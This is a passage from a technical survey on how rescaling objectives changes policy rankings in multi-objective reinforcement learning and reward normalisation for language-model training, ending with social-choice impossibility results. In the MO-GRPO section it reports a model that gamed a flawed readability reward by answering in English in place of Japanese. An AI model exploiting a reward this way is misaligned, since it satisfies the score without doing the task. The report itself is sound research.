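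Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, note that a score that mixes units this way has no direct physical interpretation. They suggest dividing signals and thresholds by known operating bounds. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) scales robustness by the range it can take, and warns that the scaled and unscaled scores may order two signals differently. If the largest possible margins are 10 m and 50 degrees, the first run scores 0.10 and the second 0.08, which reverses their order in metres and degrees. The choice of units no longer matters if the designer also converts the bounds. But the bounds now make 1 m of distance equivalent to 5 degrees of tilt, and different bounds would change that ratio.

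Applying the same strictly increasing function φ to every margin can change how a weighted sum ranks runs, but not how a minimum ranks them, because the smallest margin in each run remains the smallest. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* offers a practical example.

This 2022 paper considers a signal that usually stays between −3 and 3. The conditions "at least 10" and "at least 10 million" are equally out of reach, but the margins by which the signal misses them differ by orders of magnitude. Applying the function tanh, which squeezes every number into the range −1 to 1, brings both margins close to −1. Tanh is strictly increasing and keeps the sign of its input, so it preserves success and failure, but it doesn't determine how to compare a margin in metres with one in degrees.

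Units also affect automated testing. In falsification, engineers look for failures by changing a system's inputs step by step to lower its robustness. Suppose a car must always stay below 120 km/h or below 4,500 rpm, so a failure requires exceeding both limits at once. With margins of 30 km/h and 1,500 rpm, the robustness score is the larger number, 1,500. Driving faster reduces the speed margin but not the score, so the score doesn't reflect progress on speed. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this the scale problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. They use bandit algorithms, which learn from experience how to divide effort among alternatives, to choose which condition to work on next. They report that the method is robust to changes of scale and outperforms a leading falsification tool.

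### Scale in gradient training

Many learning methods improve a policy by making small changes to its parameters. The gradient of an objective points in the direction in parameter space in which the objective rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. One way to combine several objectives is to move along the shortest weighted average of their gradients. Unless this average is zero, a small enough step along it improves every objective.

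If two objectives have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), the shortest weighted average of the gradients is (0.5, 0.5), which weights them equally. If the designer multiplies the first objective by 10, its gradient becomes (10, 0). The averages are then (10a, 1 − a) for a between 0 and 1, and the shortest, at a = 1/101, is about (0.10, 0.99). A step in this direction points almost entirely towards the second objective. It raises both objectives at the same rate on the new scales, but in original units the first rises only a tenth as fast as the second. A plain sum of the gradients, (10, 1), would point mostly towards the first objective instead.

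Smooth rescalings whose slopes are positive everywhere don't change the points where the method can stop. A policy is Pareto-stationary if some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so that no small step improves every objective to first order. Rescaling multiplies each objective's gradient by the slope of its rescaling function. Dividing each weight by the corresponding slope, then scaling the weights to sum to 1, makes the average zero again. A strictly increasing function can still have zero slope at some point, as x³ does at 0. Rescaling an objective with x³ would make any policy where that objective equals 0 stationary, even if the policy could still improve.

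Scaling every gradient to length 1 before averaging removes the effect of all such smooth rescalings, including curved ones, because they change only the gradients' lengths. This works for transformations of a policy's overall value, but the result still depends on how the designer parametrises the policy.

### Two earlier treatments of reward scale

Abdolmaleki and colleagues, whose vacuuming robot appeared earlier, replaced weights with limits on how far each objective may change the policy. Their 2020 algorithm, MO-MPO, first computes a separate improved policy for each objective k,

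qₖ(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(Qₖ(s, a) / ηₖ),

where π is the current policy and Qₖ(s, a) is the total of reward k that the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. The algorithm chooses the number ηₖ so that qₖ stays within a distance εₖ of π, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. It then trains a single policy to match all the qₖ as closely as possible.

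The designer sets the limit εₖ, which has no units, and a larger value gives objective k more influence. If reward k becomes ten times larger, ηₖ does too, and qₖ stays the same. An added constant cancels because probabilities must sum to 1. A curved transformation of Qₖ changes qₖ because it alters the relative differences between actions.

Wang and colleagues (2024) instead chose a transformation that makes sums of reward model scores meaningful, since every strictly increasing transformation preserves the ranking of answers. They start with the difference z between an answer's score and a reference score for the same prompt, and interpret 1/(1 + e^(−z)) as the probability that the answer is good. The transformed reward is the logarithm of this probability. If the properties being scored are independent, adding their logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good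 on all of them.

For example, suppose one answer has z = 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another has 0.5 for both. The first has the higher raw total, 2 against 1. Its probabilities are 0.98 and 0.12, with a product of 0.12, while the second has 0.62 for both and a product of 0.39. The transformation preserves the ranking on each property but reverses the ranking of the totals. Improving an answer that is already well above the reference adds little to its transformed score. Wang and colleagues trained language models to be both helpful and harmless, and found substantial improvements over adding the untransformed scores. Subtracting the reference removes the arbitrary zero point for each prompt, but the designer still has to decide what counts as good enough to be the reference.

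### Normalising each reward separately

Recent work has concentrated on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. With several rewards, practitioners usually add them and then normalise the total.

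The reward that varies most then dominates the advantage. Ichihara and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Their method, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding, which makes both correlations 0.71. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each reward separately, but allows weights on the normalised rewards and then normalises their sum across the whole training batch.

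| Method | Rescalings without effect | What the designer or method still fixes |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on a sum of rewards | adding a constant to any reward; multiplying all rewards by the same constant | a weight for each reward, in its own unit |
| MO-MPO | positive affine rescaling of each objective | a limit εₖ for each objective |
| Log-probability transformation of Wang and colleagues | adding a constant to all scores for a prompt, including the reference | a reference score for each reward; equal weights in the sum |
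| MO-GRPO | positive affine rescaling of each reward | equal weights on normalised rewards |
| GDPO | positive affine rescaling of each reward | chosen weights on normalised rewards |

None of these methods removes the effect of curved transformations in general. Three answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have normalised values of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, but squaring the rewards first changes these to −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37. The exception is a reward with only two possible values. Any strictly increasing transformation of two values is equivalent to an affine one, so normalising each reward separately removes its effect.

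Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. They trained three small language models and used GPT-4o-mini to compare their translations with those of the untrained models. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The GRPO-trained model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese by writing in English. MO-GRPO reached 0.69 on readability and 0.66 on accuracy. GPT-4o-mini rated the MO-GRPO translations better than the untrained model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% for GRPO.

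Part of this advantage comes from a flaw in the readability reward. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. After Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for the wrong language, these figures fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the judge's preference rates were close, at 71.5% and 74.0%. Using fixed means and standard deviations, estimated in advance from other translation data, also prevented the problem. A reasonable choice of scale may therefore be enough, without normalising each group separately.

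Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with GDPO on several tasks. For tool calling, which requires a model to call the right external functions in the right format, they averaged results over five training runs. For mathematics, they rewarded both correctness and keeping answers to at most 4,000 tokens, and tested the models on AIME competition problems, among others.

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
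|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

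GDPO does better than GRPO in every row, although neither improves on the original accuracy on AIME. On some other mathematics tests, GRPO is slightly more accurate. Both mathematics rewards are 0 or 1, so a difference in units can't explain GDPO's gains there. Liu and colleagues attribute them to distinctions that GRPO loses. In a group of two answers, GRPO gives the better one the same advantage whether it earns one or two more rewards than the other, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage for two more rewards as for one.

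*Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with one reward that combines agreement among answers with correct format and another for the model's confidence. When the rewards were normalised separately, accuracy held its peak through training, reaching 73.0% on the school mathematics test GSM8K, whereas it peaked early and then declined when they were added before normalisation.

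### What weights mean after normalisation

Normalising each reward separately changes the exchange rate that the designer stated. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to describe images, proves that two answers with the same weighted total can then have different advantages. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) confirms that multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change its normalised values, while the prescribed weights remain. GDPO applies its weights after normalisation, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) also states, so a weight of 2 applies to a reward measured in standard deviations within a group, whatever its original unit.

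These standard deviations depend on the group, just as ranges depend on the available policies. If we normalise the robot's objectives by their standard deviations, equal weights amount to a safety weight about 87 times the speed weight, and B wins. Adding the policy with one delivery per hour and a p of 0.50 to the group lowers the ratio to about 18, and A wins.

In training, the exchange rate between length and correctness can also change from one prompt to the next with the model's behaviour, even though the designer has set a single weight. Suppose a group has 16 answers, and the length reward is 1 for an answer within the limit and 0 otherwise. Normalisation divides this reward by its standard deviation in the group. If eight answers are too long, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the weight on length is multiplied by 2. If only one is too long, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the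 factor is about 4.1. If none is too long, the length reward has no influence.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether weights on the normalised rewards control behaviour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. Varying standard deviations can't fully explain this, because GRPO, which normalises only the total, was about as insensitive to the weight. Liu and colleagues think the main reason is that the length reward is much easier to earn than the correctness reward, so the model optimises for it even at a low weight.

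They gained more control by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long answers. But the new length reward is no longer a separate objective. Like the collision penalty on the delivery robot's speed, it already includes a judgment about how to combine the two objectives.

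## Expected, accumulated and discounted rewards break the invariance

The proofs of invariance apply to a policy's final value on each objective. Applying a strictly increasing function earlier, to the individual rewards or their totals, can reverse which policy is better.

### Rewards, returns and expected returns

The return of one run, or trajectory, is the sum of its rewards. A policy's value is its expected return, the average over all the trajectories it may produce.

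A two-step run with rewards of 3 and 0 has a total of 3, less than the total of 4 for a run with rewards of 2 and 2. Squaring is strictly increasing for non-negative numbers, but squaring each reward changes the totals to 9 and 8, which reverses the order. The new totals are not a function of the old ones, because a run with rewards of 4 and 0 also has a total of 4, but its squared rewards add up to 16 instead of 8.

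Even adding a constant to each reward can change the order when runs differ in length. A one-step run with a reward of 3 ranks above a two-step run with a reward of 1 per step, since their totals are 3 and 2. Adding 2 to every reward changes the totals to 5 and 6, which reverses the order.

Averaging causes a similar problem. Suppose a safe policy always has a return of 4, while a risky policy has a return of 0 or 9 with equal probability. The risky policy has the higher expected return, 4.5. If the designer takes the square root of each return before averaging, the safe policy scores 2 and the risky one 1.5. If the policies tie on a second objective, the risky policy dominates before the transformation and the safe one dominates after it. The lexicographic ranking also reverses, whichever objective has priority. A positive affine function aG + b of the return G never has this effect, because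 its average is a times the average of G, plus b.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that a designer may have good reasons to apply curved functions at several of these layers in the same problem. In their example, a company assigns three employees to three tasks that involve toxic substances. An employee's dose for the day is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the employee's skill, plus some random variation. Two S-shaped curves turn doses into scores between 0 and 1. The curve for a single day has its midpoint at a dose of 25, and the curve for a 30-day month has its midpoint at 400. Here are two possible schedules, leaving out the random variation:

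| Schedule | Highest daily dose | Monthly dose | Score on the worst day | Score for the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 0.75, most toxic task every day | 17.5 | 525 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Skill 0.2, most toxic task once, least toxic task on other days | 56 | 288 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The daily curve strongly favours the first schedule, and the monthly curve strongly favours the second. Long-term harm depends on a third quantity, the average dose over many months. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a responsible employer should consider all these effects together, but existing methods apply a curved function at only one layer.

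### Discounting

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 2 in five steps is worth 2 × 0.9⁵ = 1.18, more than a reward of 1 now. With γ = 0.8, it is worth only 0.66, so the order reverses.

Changing the discount factor does not simply rescale the return. With a discount factor of 0.9, an immediate reward of 1.18 and a reward of 2 in five steps have the same return (up to rounding), so applying any function to that return would give both the same new value. With a discount factor of 0.8, however, their returns are 1.18 and 0.66.

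The Pareto set can also change. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) adapts an example that White published in 1982. At every step, the agent chooses among three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). It can repeat one action forever, or alternate between (3, 0) and (0, 3), starting with (3, 0).

| Discount factor | Value of repeating (1, 1) | Value of alternating |
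|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (10, 10) | (15.8, 14.2) |
| 0.4 | (1.67, 1.67) | (3.57, 1.43) |

Alternating dominates repeating (1, 1) whenever γ is above 0.5. At 0.4, neither policy dominates the other, because discounting shrinks alternating's later rewards on the second objective too much. Among these four policies, repeating (1, 1) is therefore in the Pareto set at 0.4 but not at 0.9, although the rewards are the same. White used this example to show that a policy that changes its action over time can dominate one that doesn't. If the agent could only repeat a single action, all three remaining policies would be in the Pareto set at any discount factor.

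### Randomised policies

The delivery robot's two safety scales gave the same Pareto set for its four policies. They no longer do if the robot can choose a policy at random. Suppose it tosses a fair coin when it enters service and follows either A or C from then on.

| Option | Deliveries per hour | Probability p of no collision | Mean number of trips to a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.90 | 10 |
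| B | 6 | 0.96 | 25 |
| C | 2 | 0.99 | 100 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 6 | 0.945 | 55 |

On the probability scale, B dominates the coin toss because they tie on deliveries and B is safer, but on the scale of trips, the coin toss dominates B. The Pareto set is A, B and C on the first scale, and A, C and the coin toss on the second.

Both averages are correct. The proofs of invariance don't apply because, with the coin toss, the mean number of trips is no longer a function of p. Applying the formula 1/(1 − p) to the coin toss's p of 0.945 gives 18.2 trips, and B would still dominate. But the formula assumes that trips are independent, and a single toss makes them dependent, since a robot that draws C is safer on every trip. The mean is therefore the average of 10 and 100, which is 55. This differs from 18.2 because averaging after a nonlinear transformation generally gives a different result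 from transforming the average.

If the robot tossed the coin before every trip, trips would be independent and the mean would be 18.2. The robot would also make only about 3.3 deliveries per hour, because half would take 6 minutes and half would take 30. B would then dominate on both scales.

The single toss affects priority orders less. With safety first, the ranking changes from C, B, coin toss, D, A to C, coin toss, B, D, A, but C stays on top. An average can't exceed the best value in it, so a random choice among policies can never rank above the lexicographically best policy.

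Dominance loses its invariance in the same way that weighted sums do if policies can be mixed at random. A random choice between two policies has a value vector on the segment between theirs, so allowing every such mixture makes the whole convex hull available. Roijers and colleagues show that it is then enough to find policies that maximise some weighted sum, because mixtures of these provide the rest of the Pareto set. B therefore stays in the Pareto set only on a scale where it maximises some weighted sum, as it does for probabilities but not for trips.

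A designer can restore the invariance for the robot by ruling out mixtures, and sometimes there are other reasons to do so. Roijers and colleagues discuss a system that recommends drug treatments. If it gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next little relief with few side effects, the average may look excellent, but each patient would probably find their own treatment undesirable.

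### Utility of the average or average utility

Many designers rank value vectors with a utility function u, which turns each vector into one score and, unlike a weighted sum, may be nonlinear. Roijers and colleagues distinguish two ways of applying u to G, the vector of returns from one trajectory. Scalarised expected return (SER) is the utility of the average return, u(E[G]), and expected scalarised return (ESR) is the average utility, E[u(G)].

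In their example, simplified here by leaving out discounting, a risky action leads to returns of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and a safe action always leads to (1, 1). The utility is the product of the two returns. The risky action has average returns of (1.5, 1.5), so under SER it scores 2.25 and beats the safe action, which scores 1. Under ESR, the risky action scores 0 because the product is 0 on every trajectory, so the safe action beats it with a score of 1.

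SER suits a user who runs the policy many times and benefits from the accumulated results. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that processes many videos each day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay. ESR suits a patient who will have a treatment only once. According to Hayes and colleagues, SER is more common in multi-objective reinforcement learning, while ESR is more common in game theory. The two criteria always agree when u is a weighted sum.

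Mertens and colleagues also describe a third criterion, which applies the utility to the rewards at each step and then adds up the results. They suggest it for a car that may hit obstacles, because injury risk rises steeply with the force of each impact, and many light impacts aren't equivalent to one heavy one.

| Criterion | Score of a policy | Rescaling that the designer can offset by restating u | Functions of u that never change the ranking |
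|---|---|---|---|
| Utility at each step | E[u(r₁) + γu(r₂) + …] | of each step's rewards | positive affine, if all runs have the same length |
| ESR | E[u(G)] | of each trajectory's returns | positive affine |
| SER | u(E[G]) | of each policy's expected returns | strictly increasing |

Each criterion is therefore equivariant under curved rescaling at one layer. If someone records the squares of non-negative returns, a designer who uses ESR can take square roots inside u to preserve every trajectory's utility. This doesn't work for SER, because the average of the squares does not determine the average of the returns. For example, a sure return of 5 and an even chance of 1 or 7 both have an average square of 25, but their average returns are 5 and 4. Under either criterion, the designer can adjust u to compensate for affine rescaling of the returns.

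#### Comparing whole distributions

A designer who doesn't want to choose a utility function can compare policies by the probabilities of different returns instead of by their average returns. For a single objective, one policy has first-order stochastic dominance over another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given level of return, and more likely to exceed some level. A strictly increasing function changes the levels but not these probabilities, so the relation is invariant even when the function applies to each trajectory's return.

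The drawback is that many pairs have no ranking. For example, neither the safe return of 4 nor the even chance of 0 or 9 dominates the other, because the first is more likely to exceed 3 and the second is more likely to exceed 8. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) proposes a separate dominance concept for ESR. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) adds a condition on the distribution of each objective, and proves that a policy that dominates in this stronger sense has strictly higher expected utility for a large class of utility functions.

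Percentiles are also unaffected by the order of operations. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) treats SER and ESR as special cases of a wider problem, in which the designer may summarise uncertain outcomes by something other than their average. At the 25th percentile, the safe policy's 4 beats the risky policy's 0, and at the 75th, the risky policy's 9 beats the safe policy's 4. Taking square roots changes neither ranking. A designer who uses percentiles doesn't have to choose a scale for the returns, but the choice of percentile decides the ranking.

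#### Why past rewards matter

Under ESR, the best action may depend on what the agent has already received. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the utility is the smaller of two returns, and the agent must choose between final rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has received (3, 3) so far, the totals would be (7, 7) or (3, 8), so (4, 4) is better. If it has received (5, 0), they would be (9, 4) or (5, 5), so (0, 5) is better.

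*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by including the running totals in the agent's state. Each step's reward is then the increase in the transformed return. With a square root, rewards of 4 and then 5 become 2 and then 1, which add up to 3, the square root of 9. A reward of 5 at the start would have become about 2.24. A nonlinear transformation of the return can therefore be applied one reward at a time, but only if each transformed reward depends on the earlier rewards.

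Their method can also combine the two criteria by applying one curved function to each trajectory's returns and another to the averages. In a small example, the score is the sum of the logarithms of two returns. An even mixture of two actions is best under SER, while a third action, which no weighted sum selects, is best under ESR.

### Probabilities of meeting a requirement

An objective can also be the probability that a trajectory meets some requirement. For example, the robot's p is the probability that a trip satisfies "never collide". Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) study systems with several requirements written in temporal logic in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. For a server with two clients, one objective might be the probability that every request from client 1 eventually receives a response, and the other might be the same probability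 for client 2. Such requirements are omega-regular, meaning a finite automaton can check them on an infinite run.

These objectives avoid most of the problems above. Each trajectory counts as 1 if it meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't, so curved transformations make no difference, as with any two-valued reward. The designer could score success as 100 and failure as −7 without changing the order of the policies. These objectives also have no reward sizes to transform at each step and no discount factor. But the designer can't use them to distinguish a narrow success from a comfortable one.

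Randomisation can still cause problems when the same choice applies to several runs. In an example from Etessami and colleagues, actions a₁, a₂ and a₃ reach two targets with probabilities of (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5), respectively. Suppose the designer cares about reaching a target in every one of three independent runs. An agent that mixes actions draws one at random and uses it in all three runs.

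| Choice | Success in one run | Success in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (0.6, 0) | (0.216, 0) |
| a₂ | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.512) |
| a₃ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.125, 0.125) |
| a₁ with probability 2/3, otherwise a₂ | (0.4, 0.27) | (0.144, 0.171) |

Action a₃ dominates the mixture for one run, but the mixture dominates a₃ for three runs. This reversal occurs even though each action's probability for three runs is the cube of its probability for one, and cubing is strictly increasing.

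Etessami and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether some policy can reach a given list of probabilities, in time polynomial in the size of the system. It turns the requirements into targets for the agent to reach and then solves a linear program. The resulting policy may need both randomisation and memory. The full Pareto front can have too many corners to compute in polynomial time, so they also approximate it by a set of vectors. For every achievable vector, this set contains one that is at most a factor of 1 + ε lower on each probability.

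This tolerance is not invariant. With ε = 0.02, a p of 0.98 is an acceptable approximation of 0.99, but the same approximation replaces a mean of 100 trips with a mean of 50.

Probabilities of this kind can also be put in a priority order. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) shows how an agent can learn to maximise the probability of meeting a single requirement without a model of its environment. The method translates the requirement into an automaton and reduces the problem to reaching a target, which standard learning algorithms can handle. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) cites another paper by Hahn and others on lexicographic omega-regular objectives. In the example with three actions, a priority order that puts the first target first selects a₁, which raises the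 probability of reaching the first target by 0.1 but lowers the probability of reaching the second by 0.5. The choice is the same for one run or three, with or without mixtures.

### What a single reward function can express

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that designers cannot, in general, translate a priority order into one ordinary reward function for training the agent. The paper considers scalar Markov rewards, which are single numbers that depend only on the agent's current situation and action. Such a reward expresses a multi-objective task if it ranks all policies, including randomised ones, in the order that the task requires, with the environment and discount factor unchanged.

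The main theorem is that if some scalar Markov reward expresses the task, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

1. For each policy, list how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions discounted. The policy's value under any reward is a linear function of this list.
2. The task ranks policies only by their values on the objectives. Two policies with the same value vector must therefore tie under the single reward.
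3. Because policies can randomise, the possible lists include every small change around some point in the space that they span. A change that leaves all the objectives the same must therefore leave the value under the single reward the same, anywhere in this space.
4. A linear function with this property is a weighted sum of the objectives, possibly plus a constant.

Therefore, no scalar Markov reward expresses a priority order, except in degenerate cases, such as when only one objective varies. Skalse and Abate reach the same conclusion for ranking policies by their worst objective, counting how many objectives reach a required level, and maximising one objective once another has reached its required level.

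The robot example shows why randomised policies matter. For the four original policies, a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on deliveries and 1,000 on p reproduces the safety-first order C, B, D, A. A policy M that follows A with probability 1/3 and C otherwise has the same p as B, 0.96, but makes only 4.67 deliveries per hour. The safety-first order ranks B above M, so a weighted sum that reproduces it must give deliveries a positive weight.

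A policy that follows A with probability 0.01 and B otherwise has a p of 0.9594, so the priority order ranks it below M. The weighted sum ranks it above M, by 965.4 to 964.7. A larger weight on p would correct this case, but a smaller probability of following A would then bring the error back.

The result depends on requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal, a suitable reward exists whenever that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current situation. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. They add that specialised algorithms can still learn many of these tasks, including priority orders. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement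 Learning* (2023) compares the expressivity of 17 ways of specifying a task, including temporal logic and multi-objective reinforcement learning.

A second theorem, proved by Skalse and Abate, applies to two scalar Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, the return under one must be a positive affine function of the return under the other. A designer therefore can't apply a square root or a logarithm to the return by rewriting the rewards, unless the rewards depend on the past, as they do in the method of Kim and colleagues. There are exceptions in particular environments where only some trajectories are possible.

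Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on the discount factor is necessary. An example shows that the theorem fails when the discount factor is 0.1. Suppose three actions have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The first step at which two trajectories differ in reward decides which has the higher return, because all later rewards, discounted to that step, total at most a third of a point. Changing the 3 to a 4 raises this limit to 0.44, which is still less than 1, the smallest difference between two rewards. Both sets of rewards therefore rank all trajectories identically, but no affine function turns 0, 1 and 3 into 0, 1 and 4.

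## Why a complete ranking with this invariance must put one objective first

Pareto dominance and lexicographic orders both stay the same when each objective is rescaled separately, but of the two, only a lexicographic order ranks every pair of options. Theorems from social choice theory, which studies how to combine the interests of several people into one ranking, show that no other complete ranking has this invariance and also meets a few other conditions. Under those conditions, a designer cannot have a complete ranking with this invariance that puts a compromise such as B first.

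### Individuals as objectives

d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, review rules that start from numbers for how good each option is for each individual and produce one ranking for society. They point out that the numbers need not be utilities and that the framework can be read as multi-objective decision theory. On that reading, each individual is an objective. The rule receives a table like the robot's, with a row for each policy and a column for each objective, and returns a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.

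Their version of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to any finite number of objectives and has five conditions:

- There are at least three options.
- The rule returns a ranking for every possible table of numbers.
- The ranking of two options depends only on the values of those two options (pairwise independence).
- An option that is better than another on every objective ranks above it (weak Pareto).
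- The ranking stays the same if the designer applies a strictly increasing function to each column, possibly a different one for each (invariance to separate rescaling).

If a rule meets all five conditions, the same objective takes priority in every table. Whenever two options differ on that objective, the one with the higher value ranks higher, regardless of the other objectives. When the columns represent people, social choice theorists call the person whose column takes priority a dictator.

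For the robot, the theorem implies that B can never come first, because A is faster and C is safer. The same is true of any Pareto-optimal option that is not best on any objective.

With only two options, the designer could avoid this result by choosing the option that is better on more objectives. With more options, counting objectives may not produce a ranking. Among the robot's policies, A ties with both B and D, since it is better than each on one objective and worse on the other, but B beats D on both objectives.

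Pairwise independence excludes the rank totals described earlier. They are invariant to every separate rescaling, but how they order A and B can depend on the values of other policies. Pairwise independence excludes sums normalised by the range for the same reason. A designer can therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion by letting other policies affect how two policies compare, but then has to decide which other policies to include.

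### How the proof works

The proof by d'Aspremont and Gevers first derives weights and then shows that only one of them can be positive.

1. Together, the conditions imply that there is a single ranking of value vectors that applies to every table. If one option's vector ranks strictly above another's, so does the option.
2. Adding a constant to an objective changes nothing, so only the differences between two vectors matter. Call a list of differences an improvement if adding it to a vector produces one that ranks higher.
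3. Adding two improvements gives another improvement, because the ranking is transitive. Multiplying an improvement by a positive number also gives an improvement, because the designer may change the units of all objectives by the same factor. The improvements therefore form a convex set, and this set does not contain zero.
4. A plane through zero then has all the improvements on one side of it, or on the plane itself. In other words, there are weights, not all zero, for which no improvement has a negative weighted total. None of the weights is negative, because a gain on every objective is always an improvement.
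5. Every change with a positive weighted total is an improvement. If it were not, its reverse plus a tiny gain on every objective would be an improvement with a negative total.
6. Suppose that two objectives have positive weights. Take a change that gains on the first and loses on the second, with a positive total. Multiplying the second objective by a large enough constant makes the total negative, which reverses the ranking and violates invariance. Only one objective can therefore have a positive weight, and any gain on it is an improvement.

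The earlier robot example illustrates step 6. A overtook B because the designer switched from measuring deliveries per hour to deliveries per day without adjusting the weights.

The proof rescales objectives only by adding constants and multiplying by positive constants, so invariance to separate affine rescaling is enough. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, give a more direct reason, which they credit to the economist Amartya Sen. Under pairwise independence, the ranking of two options depends only on their own values for each objective, and some increasing affine function matches any given increasing function at those two values. For example, changing p to 1/(1 − p) takes A's 0.90 to 10 and B's 0.96 to 25, and so does the affine function 250p − 215. The two functions give different values for C, 100 and 32.5, but C's value doesn't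 affect the comparison of A with B.

Repeating the argument gives a lexicographic order, as Luce and Raiffa suggested in 1957. This requires a stronger Pareto condition, that an option ranks above any option it dominates. Among options that tie on the deciding objective, the remaining objectives meet the same conditions, so one of them decides whenever the options differ on it. The same step applies to any further ties until no objectives are left. With two objectives, only the two priority orders meet the conditions. Under weak Pareto alone, the list of deciding objectives may end before it includes every objective.

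d'Aspremont and Gevers also describe a result that Krause published in 1995, which drops the Pareto condition and requires only that options with identical value vectors tie. The ranking is still lexicographic, but it may ignore some objectives and reverse others, preferring lower values to higher ones.

### Treating the objectives symmetrically

A designer who doesn't want to favour any objective might require that rearranging the numbers in a value vector doesn't change its rank, so that (0, 10) and (10, 0) tie. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if a complete ranking of value vectors has this symmetry and is invariant to separate affine rescaling, all options tie.

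The robot's B and D show how this happens. By symmetry, (0, 10) ties with (10, 0). Now multiply the first objective by 0.6, and replace each value x of the second with 0.904x + 0.96. This leaves (0, 10) unchanged and moves (10, 0) to (6, 0.96), which is B. By invariance, (0, 10) ties with B. If we instead use 0.5x for the first objective and 0.906x + 0.94 for the second, (10, 0) moves to (5, 0.94), which is D, so (0, 10) also ties with D. B and D therefore tie, even though B dominates D.

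The same construction works for any other option if we replace 0 with a number below all the values involved and 10 with a number above them. With more than two objectives, the proof uses a longer list of numbers and shifts each one by one place.

A weaker kind of symmetry requires only that swapping two whole columns of the table leaves the ranking unchanged. This is compatible with full invariance. Rank totals, for example, have both properties, because it doesn't matter which column contributes which points. But under pairwise independence and a Pareto condition, the weaker symmetry implies the stronger one, and every option would then have to tie.

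### Allowing fewer rescalings

If the designer can rule out some rescalings, for instance because the objectives share a unit, other complete rankings become possible. The following table applies to a single ranking of value vectors, as in the first step of the proof, that places each option above any option it dominates.

| Rescalings with no effect | Ranking that remains | Additional conditions |
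|---|---|---|
| A separate increasing function for each objective | Lexicographic order | None |
| One increasing function for all objectives | Leximin | Symmetry; separability; exclusion of leximax |
| A separate constant added to each objective, with one change of unit for all | Weighted sum | Continuity |
| A separate change of unit for each objective, with all values positive | Weighted product | Continuity |

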